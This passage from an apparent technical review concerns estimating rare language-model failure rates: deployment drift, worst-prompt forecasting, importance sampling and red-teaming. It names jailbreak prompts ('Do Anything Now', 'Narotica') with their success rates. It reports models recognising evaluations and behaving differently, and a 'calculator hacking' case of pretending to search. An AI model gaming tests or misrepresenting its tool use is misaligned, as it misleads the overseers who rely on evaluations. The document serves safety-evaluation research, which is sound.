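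A log can also match production on one measure but not another. English makes up 53% of WildChat's turns, which looks about right for ChatGPT, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that just over half of active users mainly write in another language. But the most common languages after English are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic on ChatGPT, and Chinese and Russian in WildChat. Spanish makes up less than 3% of WildChat's turns, so a failure that occurs only in Spanish would be badly underrepresented. On topics, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found more writing and self-expression, and less practical guidance, in WildChat's Australian conversations than in OpenAI's global figures.

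What people send also changes over time. The non-work share of ChatGPT use rose from 53% to more than 70% in the period that Chatterji and colleagues studied. A separate 2026 study, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It found that writing briefly exceeded 40% of Brazilian conversations, then fell sharply. New features also lead people to send new kinds of prompts. After an image model was released in April 2026, the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. A test set from the month before would have contained few prompts that used the new model's abilities.

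Average message length is a poor guide to the length of a typical prompt. In WildChat, the standard deviation of message length is 1,609 tokens, more than five times the average, so a small number of very long messages must account for much of the text. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a newer collection, the median user message was 13 tokens long. Conversation length is similarly uneven, with 3.7% of WildChat conversations running beyond ten turns. A test made up of one-line questions would cover most messages but omit the long ones.

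Finally, real users repeat themselves and copy each other. Zhao and colleagues found seven jailbreak prompts from the internet that users had pasted into WildChat's chatbots 9,845 times in total. One of them, "Narotica", appeared 3,903 times from only 211 users, or about 18 times per user, and a toxicity filter flagged text in 62% of the responses. Another, "Do Anything Now", appeared 2,337 times from 531 users and worked 16% of the time. Such copying makes rare inputs common. It also means that queries are not independent, so failures from these prompts come in clusters.

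### Tests built from real traffic

Taking test prompts from production can reduce the shift between evaluation and deployment. OpenAI has long done this with its "Challenging Prompts", production prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, instead drew conversations uniformly from recent ChatGPT traffic. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next response. An automatic judge then checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of flagged responses to forecast the rate after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026.

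When a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation using uniformly sampled prompts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts on the same categories. This is probably because prompts chosen for past failures reflect an old model's weaknesses, and a new model may fail on different ones.

The forecasts of the rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was not significantly better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better in 11 of 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 in which the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was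 35.2.

Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. To check this, they ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and from its predecessor's. Without the environment errors, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for forecasts across similar models a few months apart, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that old conversations would predict the effects of a major new ability.

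Tools are a particular problem because a real agent's actions change its environment. For Codex, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services. When a model had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 11.6% before the simulator had these resources. Simpler simulations leave more untested. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a screening system for customer-service agents that can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, but it replaces any tool that would change a record with a mock, so the conversations don't involve delays, stored data or side effects.

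Simulating the user introduces further differences. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that 6.9% of real users' turns were "empty", contributing nothing to the task, compared with 18.6% to 50.5% for most models trained to imitate users. Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by generating only one response per conversation, and found that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early trials.

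Outsiders can use the same method with public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had OpenAI models answer about 100,000 WildChat prompts. Of the resulting predictions, 95% were off by at most a factor of 11, on rates that ranged over four orders of magnitude. That is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but not to tell whether a new model is twice as safe as an old one. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely related to agents as for the rest, which makes sense because WildChat contains little agentic work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns, and 3% contained only a greeting.

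Even an evaluation set that perfectly copied production traffic would be smaller than deployment. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million. The chance of missing it is about 90%, the same as the chance that a set of 1,000 prompts misses a type of prompt with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. Because the simulation takes one response per conversation, it also cannot separate input-space rarity from sampling-space rarity.

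### When a model recognises a test

Test prompts can differ from real ones in ways nobody intended. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. In every group of traditional tests, it classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. In its reasoning, the model mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the production conversations it misclassified involved schoolwork or users informally testing the model.

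A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in such a test in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in production. It reasoned about how somebody would oversee or grade its work in 62% and 76% of test samples, compared with 0.12% in production. The rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of production on every measure.

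Training can increase a model's awareness of being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of one model in the same training run. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that such awareness had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

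If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its failure probability p(x) on test prompts differs from that on the deployment prompts they are meant to represent. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts that look natural and 0.1% of prompts that look like tests. An evaluation made up only of test-like prompts would give a failure rate of 0.1%, however many prompts it had. If 5.38% of production traffic also looked like tests, the failure rate in deployment would be 0.95%.

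A traditional safety test can understate the failure rate in deployment if the model recognizes that it is being tested. It can also overstate the rate, because developers often pick difficult prompts. The score alone does not show which effect is larger.

A model that tried to behave well only in tests would still mistake many real conversations for tests. Given a million production conversations and 1,000 test prompts, a detector with these error rates would flag about 53,800 real conversations as tests, along with nearly all the actual tests. Over 98% of the conversations in which such a model tried to behave well would therefore be real.

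### Forecasting the worst prompt

If deployment queries differ from the evaluation set only in number, a small test may still help predict failures in deployment. A prompt that produces no failure in one output can have a failure probability p(x) of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, and such differences suggest how high p(x) might be for the worst prompt in a larger deployment. Jones and colleagues use them to forecast worst-query risk, the highest p(x) among n deployment prompts, from tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts.

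They first convert each p(x) into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p(x))

The logarithms are natural, and a higher p(x) gives a higher score. The researchers then take the ten highest scores in the test. For each, they calculate the share of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score. Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives the forecast for n prompts. In terms of p(x), the line amounts to

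−log(highest p(x) among n prompts) ≈ C n^(−k)

where the constants C and k come from the fit.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the highest p(x) is 0.001 and the tenth-highest is 0.0001. The highest represents the worst of 1,000 prompts, and the tenth-highest represents the worst of 100. For simplicity, assume the line passes through both points.

| Prompts | −log p(x) of the worst prompt | p(x) of the worst prompt |
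|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 0.02 |

Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −log p(x) by 0.75, which corresponds to a k of about 0.125. Since −log p(x) never falls below zero, the forecast probability never exceeds 1. Multiplying p(x) by ten at each step would give an impossible probability of 10 at 10 million prompts.

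The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. The largest values in samples from many distributions tend towards one of three forms. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a high threshold falls exponentially, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel partly by analogy with the way a model's errors shrink during training. That argument is weak by itself, and the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts were.

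### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Jones and colleagues repeatedly split these prompts into small test sets and larger "deployments" of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Sampling enough outputs for every prompt would have taken a lot of compute, so they mostly defined failure as one specific harmful sentence per question, whose probability they could calculate directly from the model. They tested two Claude models and their base versions.

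The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. For deployments of 10,000 prompts, increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the average error from 2.15 to 1.29 orders of magnitude.

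The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues compare this with the 50% they would expect from an unbiased method, but the upward bias is probably larger than this comparison suggests. The method forecasts the p(x) that one prompt in n exceeds, and at least one of n random prompts exceeds that level 63% of the time, so even an exact forecast of the level would be too low that often. The upward bias helps a developer deciding whether to release a model, because forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones.

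For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts. Its worst-query forecasts were wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average and too low 72% of the time. The curve's shape depends mostly on ordinary prompts, which are a poor guide to the extremes. They call this baseline log-normal, meaning that −log p(x) is log-normal, whereas Biroli's log-normal model applies to p(x) itself.

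The fitted line's advantage was greater for behaviour frequency, the share of prompts whose p(x) exceeds a threshold. In tests where prompts above the threshold were too rare to show up, the line's forecasts were off by a factor of about 6 on average, and the bell curve's by a factor of several thousand. For aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure, the average error was a factor of about 20 for the line and about 300 for the bell curve.

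Counting only one fixed sentence as a failure misses outputs that give the same dangerous information in other words. To include these, Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which they sampled at least 100 outputs per prompt and counted any output that contained a key term. For deployments of up to 10,000 prompts, the forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. When the highest p(x) was below one half in the test but above it in deployment, the method correctly forecast a value above one half 75% of the time. The method also worked on less hostile inputs. With 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, it forecast the highest probability that the model would choose a power-seeking or similar answer to a multiple-choice question, with an average error of 0.06 orders of magnitude.

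### Opposite ends of the distribution

The formula for the worst prompt looks much like the power law for repeated attempts, but worst-query risk in a large deployment depends on the prompts with the highest p(x). The power law describes the share of requests on a list that have not yet produced a failure after many attempts at each. That share depends on the requests with the lowest p(x), because the others have already failed.

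If 1,000 prompts each have a failure probability p(x) of 0.01 per attempt and each is sent 1,000 times, the worst-query risk is 0.01, but almost every prompt fails at least once. Raising p(x) for a few prompts increases the worst-query risk but barely changes how many prompts fail, while lowering it to near zero for a few prompts reduces the number that fail without changing the worst-query risk.

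| Prompts | Worst-query risk | Share unbroken after 1,000 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with p(x) = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.004% |
| Replace one with p(x) = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.004% |
| Replace 100 with p(x) = 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 10% |

Making the hardest requests even harder to break will flatten the curve for repeated attempts, but it won't reduce the risk from the worst prompt. Patching that prompt could greatly reduce worst-query risk while leaving the curve unchanged. A good fit at one end of the distribution is therefore no evidence for a forecast at the other.

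The line is also reliable only if the top of the distribution is smooth, with some prompts that nearly fail as well as some that do. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 prompts always fails and the rest have a p(x) near 1 in a million. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none of the failing ones. The ten highest scores would then all come from prompts that almost never fail, and would not reveal the ones that always do. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

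### New prompts from the same source

The main limit of these forecasts is that test and deployment prompts came from the same distribution. For each question, one model wrote all 100,000 prompts from the same instructions, and the researchers divided them at random. The experiments therefore test whether the forecasts hold for larger numbers of prompts, but not whether they hold when the distribution changes. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new applications for it. They suggest drawing test prompts from past traffic or a small trial release.

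The prompt counts also cover only attempts at a particular goal, not all queries. If 1 query in 100,000 asked about a given substance, a deployment would receive 90,000 such prompts in every 9 billion queries, which is between three and four days of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. If requests about that substance became ten times as common, the same number would arrive in about nine hours, and an earlier forecast in days would be out of date.

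Angell and colleagues ran a similar test with a better measure of harm. Instead of the probability of one sentence, they used estimates of the probability of any output that their judge considered harmful. They split Grok-3's 7,725 rewrites of harmful requests at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation prompts with a p(x) of at most τ, the forecast is

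chance that at least one of n prompts has p(x) above τ = 1 − F(τ)^n

For instance, if 1% of evaluation prompts have a p(x) above 0.1, the forecast chance of encountering at least one such prompt among 100 is 63%. Angell and colleagues report that such forecasts closely matched the deployment set at a range of thresholds.

However, they describe only a random split of the rewrites, with no step to keep rewrites of the same request together. With such a split, about 7 or 8 of a request's 25 rewrites would go into the evaluation set and the rest into the deployment set. The chance that all 25 would go into the same set is about 1 in 7,500, so almost certainly every request, or all but one or two, appeared in both sets. The "unseen" prompts were therefore new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set.

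This makes the test easier than forecasting the risk from new requests. Suppose the highest failure probabilities all belonged to five wordings of one request. The random split would leave all five out of the evaluation set 17% of the time. Assigning whole requests to one side or the other would leave them out 70% of the time. The wordings of a request can differ by orders of magnitude in p(x), so the random split was not a trivial test, but it gives little evidence about untested kinds of request.

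The experiment also provides little evidence about scale, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. The formula uses only the observed shares, so it gives a probability of zero for any threshold above the highest p(x) in the evaluation. The line that Jones and colleagues fit can forecast a prompt with a higher p(x), but doing so requires assuming a shape for the tail.

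A harder test would be to estimate p(x) on one month's real prompts, forecast the next month's worst prompt, and then look for it. Williams and colleagues came closest by using one model's traffic to forecast the next model's behaviour, but they forecast average rates, which depend mostly on common failures. No one yet knows how well the worst prompt can be forecast when users change what they send.

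## Estimating failure rates too small to count

Forecasts of the worst deployment prompt start from values of p(x) on test prompts. The obvious way to estimate p(x) is to sample many outputs from the prompt and count the failures. A sample of n outputs contains about n × p(x) failures, and the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(n × p(x)). Precision therefore depends on the number of failures found. Ten failures give a relative standard error of 32%, and 100 give 10%.

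| True rate | Outputs for one failure on average | Outputs for a 32% standard error | Outputs for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about a million outputs, which would contain about ten failures. If a sample contains no failures, a tester can learn almost nothing from counting about how rare they are. The tester would expect 10,000 good outputs in a row whether the failure rate was 1 in a million, a billion or a trillion.

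### Drawing from a different distribution

Importance sampling is a standard method for rare events in fields such as finance and manufacturing. The tester draws outputs from a second distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are common. Each failing output then gets a weight, which is its probability under the original model, P(y), divided by its probability under the proposal, Q(y). The estimate is

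p(x) ≈ (1/n) × sum over failing outputs y of P(y)/Q(y)

A failing output y appears with probability Q(y) and contributes P(y)/Q(y), so its average contribution is P(y). Summing P(y) over all failing outputs gives p(x).

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request once in a million outputs. When it complies, it usually starts to refuse and then answers, but occasionally it answers at once. The table compares two proposals.

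| Output | Original model | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 2 in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.000002 | 0.5 | 0.0000004 |
| Starts to refuse, then answers | 8 in 10 million | 0.4 | 0.000002 | 1 in 10 million | 8 |
| Refuses | 0.999999 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

With the balanced proposal, 1,000 draws contain about 500 failures. Their weights add up to about 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives the true failure rate, 1 in a million. The standard error is about 3% of that rate, and plain counting would need a billion outputs to match it.

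The lopsided proposal makes failures just as common, but nearly all of them are immediate answers. In 9,999 of 10,000 runs, a sample of 1,000 outputs contains none of the other kind, and the estimate is about 2 in 10 million, which is five times too low. The weights in such a run are all the same, so nothing looks wrong. In the remaining run, one output with a weight of 8 raises the estimate to 0.008, which is 8,000 times too high. The estimates average out to 1 in a million, so the method is statistically unbiased, but almost anyone who used it would get an estimate that is too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

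An ideal proposal would produce only failing outputs, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal the failure rate p(x), so a single draw would give the rate exactly. Building that proposal would require already knowing p(x). *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests how closely practical methods approximate this proposal, on 21 pairs of prompts and behaviours with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10.

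Importance sampling doesn't remove the judge's errors. Refusals should count as zero in the formula. But if the judge wrongly flags one of the 500 refusals under the balanced proposal as a failure, its weight of 2 raises the estimate from 1 in a million to 2 in 1,000. On average, wrong flags add as much to the estimate as they would under plain counting. These errors are easier to find, though, because a person can read the few flagged outputs with the largest weights.

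### Searching over prompts

The same formula works on the input axis, with prompts in place of outputs. The tester draws prompts from a distribution in which failing prompts are common, then weights each by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. Wu and Hilton did this for their three small models at temperature 0, counting it as a failure when the model ranked a chosen token first. Each method could run the model 65,536 times per target token, but the targets came up for at most one in 100,000 random prompts, so plain sampling would usually have found nothing.

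Wu and Hilton's first search method treats each position in the prompt separately. It uses the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the target token's score, to favour tokens that raise that score. The second method, adapted from an automated jailbreaking method, takes a random walk through possible prompts, replacing one token at a time. It can find tokens that matter only in combination. The first method did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

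Any red-teaming method can become an estimator in this way if the tester can calculate how likely each prompt is under both distributions. For Wu and Hilton's random strings, a prompt's probability under the original distribution is the product of its tokens' frequencies, but nobody can calculate the probability that a ChatGPT user will type a particular message.

A search for inputs that cause a failure also needs some signal that it is getting closer to one. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. No search would find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating hashes as random. A search would face the same problem with a model that misbehaved only after a secret password.

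### Extrapolating from activations

When failures are too rare to count, activation extrapolation, a method proposed by Wu and Hilton, can estimate their rate without finding a failing prompt. The tester runs ordinary prompts, records the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) just before the output, and calculates how often activations with the same general pattern would produce the target token, which is the output that counts as a failure.

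In the main version, the researchers split each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part. Recordings from 65,536 prompts thus yield about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The calculation is valid only if the two parts are independent, which is stronger than uncorrelated. If extreme values of one part never occur with extreme values of the other, the pairing will create combinations that the model never produces.

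Both search methods were more accurate than this extrapolation, which was more accurate than plain sampling. A simpler extrapolation fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. It was barely better than guessing the same rate for every token.

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), using the same models and the same range of rates, from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. They objected that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a tester who needed the estimates would not have. Wu and Hilton had made the adjustment because their measure of error is undefined when an estimate is zero. Without it, the search methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because they found no triggering prompt. Extrapolation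 avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the rates, most of all for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu's method, multilevel splitting, estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. For example, a probability of 1 in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of 1 in 10. The method starts with many activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each step.

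The best method depends on how serious it is to overestimate or underestimate the failure rate. When the two errors counted about equally, splitting was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation did best because it usually overestimates. That tendency may be suitable for deciding whether to release a model, but it could also lead a developer to work on failures that hardly ever happen.

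Neither activation method can rule out internal states that no real prompt would produce. They also assume that rare behaviour continues a pattern visible in ordinary activations, so a mechanism that stays inactive until the model reads a password would not affect the estimate. The reference rates are also imprecise at 1 in a billion, because the 4.3 billion prompts used to measure them contain about four occurrences, which gives a standard error of 48% of the rate.

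### Sampling from a less safe model

On the output axis, the prompt stays fixed and the proposal is another model. Angell and colleagues altered each model to refuse less often, then sampled from the altered version. To keep the weights even, they could blend its next-token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. Tokens from the original model have the same probability under both distributions, so they don't affect the weight.

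With 1,000 outputs per request, the estimates mostly agreed with the 10,000-sample results. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than plain counting, and 500 were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, plain counting would find no failures in 500 outputs 95% of the time. The researchers also estimated rates of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and invented facts on small sets of leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer failure.

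This is good evidence for rates above about 1 in 1,000 but weak evidence for lower ones. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the reference sample of 10,000 outputs contains only one failure on average. The comparison also left out requests with no harmful output in that sample. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its reference rate will be at least ten times too high.

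Estimates far below that, such as Phi-4's 5 in a trillion on the question about gender, depend on the altered model failing in the same ways as the original. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same question was zero, presumably because no sampled output counted as harmful. Search over prompts produced zeros for the same reason.

Yang and colleagues point out that Angell's team needed examples of the failure to build and tune the proposal, and these can be hard to get when the failure is very rare. Yang's team instead trained a copy of the model to make a chosen event more likely, using a formula that counts partial progress toward the event. A penalty limited how far the copy moved from the original, and it increased when the weights were too uneven.

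Tests of this method covered more than 300 events with independently estimated rates as low as 1 in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters. In the family of events that was easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain counting for rates below 1 in 10 million, even with training included. On GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for such events, each from 128 outputs, were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in a billion from 1 in a million, but not from 1 in 200 million. These events were defined by whether particular tokens appeared, which is much easier to specify than whether advice is dangerous.

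### Following a trend between two models

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also used a less safe version of a model, but they blended its token scores with those of the original, Qwen 3 4B, in varying proportions instead of reweighting its outputs. They measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request, and found that the logarithm of this rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original's share increased. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of the original model's compliance rate.

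Suppose a blend with 60% of the original complies 10% of the time, and one with 70% complies 1% of the time. If the trend continues, each further ten-point increase divides the rate by ten, so the forecast for the original is 1 in 100,000. If the second rate were 2% instead of 1%, a difference of one compliant answer in 100 outputs, the forecast would be 16 times as high. The real procedure uses more blends, which makes the forecast steadier, but more samples would not correct the error if the true trend were curved.

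The reported saving of up to 30 times is based on how well each method ranks requests, not on how accurate its estimated rates are. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests that produced no compliant answer in 100 outputs, and divided them into those that produced at least one compliant answer in 100,000 outputs and those that produced none. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked a request from the first group above one from the second. A method that made every rate 100 times too high would get the same score as one with perfect estimates, so the 30 cannot be compared directly with Angell and colleagues' 10 to 20.

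By this measure, the trend method also beat importance sampling, but the importance sampling in this test drew samples directly from the less safe model, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues used to keep the weights even.

### Guiding the original model

Two other methods take all their text from the original model but concentrate the sampling on certain outputs. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used Markov chain sampling, in which each sample is a modified version of the one before. They cut an output at a random point, had the model rewrite the rest, and kept or rejected the new version according to a rule that favoured high scores on the property of interest. They then combined chains that favoured high scores to different degrees, and corrected for this preference to recover the model's original probabilities.

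The experiment used a very small model that writes children's stories, and the unwanted property was text that is hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, the Markov chains estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. Some of the smallest estimates changed by nearly their own size when the researchers doubled the length of the chains, so they are probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Many of the highest-scoring stories repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times, which scores high because the readability formula counts long words as difficult.

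Liu and colleagues propose a method that generates many outputs in parallel and gives each an equal share of the probability. At intervals, it groups the partial outputs by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copies those in the likelier groups and drops some of the others. The copies share their group's total probability. For example, if 2 of 100 partial outputs seem likely to fail, their combined probability is 0.02. Replacing them with 50 copies gives each copy 0.0004, and if five of those copies end in failure, they add 0.002 to the estimate.

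Liu and colleagues use the model's activations to form the groups. They prove that poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but not biased. The same outputs can also be rescored under a new definition of failure, whereas a proposal built for the old definition might miss the new failures.

The output-side methods have different requirements and blind spots.

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Failures it can miss |
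|---|---|---|---|
| Less safe version (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights, a judge, examples of failure | The altered model fails in the same ways as the original | Kinds of failure that the altered model seldom produces |
| Retrained copy (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights, a formula for partial credit | Training finds all the likely routes to the event | Routes that training did not make more likely |
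| Trend between models (Pernice and Aranguri) | Token scores from both models, a judge | The logarithm of the rate follows a straight line | Failures that are no more common in the less safe model |
| Markov chains (Dorman and colleagues) | Outputs, including continuations of partial text, and a graded score | Scores rise gradually on the way to a failure | Failures with no near misses |
| Copying partial outputs (Liu and colleagues) | Activations and a score for finished outputs | Partial outputs show signs of a coming failure | Failures that depend on one unlikely token |

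The last method would not help with the bleach question, because the dangerous token comes first and leaves no earlier partial outputs to compare. Markov chains have trouble with isolated failures for a similar reason. When Yang and colleagues applied Dorman's approach to their own events, it found no instances of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Covering both axes

A deployed model's overall failure rate, R, depends on both prompts and samples. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) come close to accounting for both in one estimate, using only a model's responses. They turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens from a small open model's vocabulary, send the strings as prompts and measure the length of the responses. They then use multilevel splitting to move the search towards prompts with longer responses.

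For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 responses had at least 492 tokens. Among responses to new prompts generated from that tenth, the longest tenth had at least 1,022 tokens, and at the next step the cutoff was 2,243. In the final group, about 23% of responses reached the target of 6,000 tokens. The estimated rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23, or about 2.3 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts, in which plain counting would find, on average, less than one such response.

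The ten open models in the study used greedy decoding, so their rates reflect only the choice of prompt. Claude and GPT-5.4 used their normal sampling settings, so both the prompts and the samples varied. But the procedure doesn't resend a prompt to measure its p(x), so the result can't show whether a prompt that produced a long response would do so again.

The rates also depend heavily on how the artificial prompts are built. One Nemotron model wrote at least 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of strings built from its own vocabulary, but on only 0.9% of those built from a small Qwen model's. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate how often users would see the behaviour. They checked the method against direct sampling in four cases and found good agreement, but did not test it on much rarer events. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations only where at least a tenth of the prompts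 triggered the behaviour, a rate that plain counting could measure anyway.

Importance sampling can also handle both rare prompts and rare outputs if each failure's weight is the product of a prompt weight and an output weight. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates with the kind of prompt search Wu and Hilton used. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 has a p(x) of 0.01 and the rest never fail, so that R is 1 in a million. Suppose also that a search raises the share of prompts that can fail to half of the sample, and that a less safe model fails on half of its outputs to those prompts. The next table shows the results 1,000 draws would give, with one output per prompt.

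| Sampling method | Expected failures in 1,000 draws | Standard error as a share of R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, original model | 0.001 | 3,200% |
| Ordinary prompts, less safe model | 0.05 | 450% |
| Prompt search, original model | 5 | 45% |
| Prompt search, less safe model | 250 | 5% |

The less safe model alone helps little here, because 1,000 ordinary prompts have a 90% chance of including none that can produce a failure. With both methods, each failure has a prompt weight of 0.0002 and an output weight of 0.02, and 250 of these failures give the correct rate. Real weights would vary, and multiplying them increases the variation. If uneven prompt weights reduced the precision of 1,000 draws to that of 100, and uneven output weights independently did the same, the combined estimate would have the precision of only about ten draws.

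The prompt weights also require the probability of each prompt in real traffic. Wu and Hilton suggest drawing prompts from a generative model, whose probabilities a tester could calculate, but the estimate's accuracy would depend on how well that model imitates users. Angell and colleagues give an untested formula for conversations in which a simulated user writes each new turn. The formula multiplies the output weights across turns.

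Pernice and Aranguri propose a method that does not use prompt probabilities. A tester could run an entire evaluation on each blend of the two models, including an automated multi-turn search for harmful prompts, and extrapolate the share of runs that find a failure. This works only if the straight-line trend holds for the whole evaluation, but they have tested it only on fixed prompts.

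## Why resampling and red-teaming find different failures

A tester who can only send prompts and read outputs chooses how many prompts to send (m) and how many outputs to sample for each (k), for a total of m × k outputs. Resampling means increasing k, while red-teaming means choosing different prompts.

### The same budget spent in different ways

The two models in the earlier example each fail on 1 query in 10,000. In case A, the model always fails on one prompt in 10,000, and in case B, it fails on every prompt once in 10,000 outputs on average. If a tester draws 1,000 random prompts and takes one output from each, the chance of seeing a failure is 9.5% in both cases (1 − 0.9999^1,000). Taking 100 outputs from each prompt raises the chance above 99.99% in case B, but it stays at 9.5% in case A because the extra outputs only repeat the first result.

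With 100,000 prompts and one output each, the chance of seeing at least one failure is above 99.99% for either model. The tester would see about ten failures but could not tell which model had produced them.

The next table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure for four ways to allocate 100,000 outputs. All the models have an overall failure rate, R, of 1 in 10,000.

| Prompts that can fail | 100,000 prompts, 1 output each | 10,000 prompts, 10 outputs each | 1,000 prompts, 100 outputs each | 100 prompts, 1,000 outputs each |
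|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000, always (case A) | over 99.99% | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000, with p(x) = 0.1 | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100, with p(x) = 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.8% | 63% |
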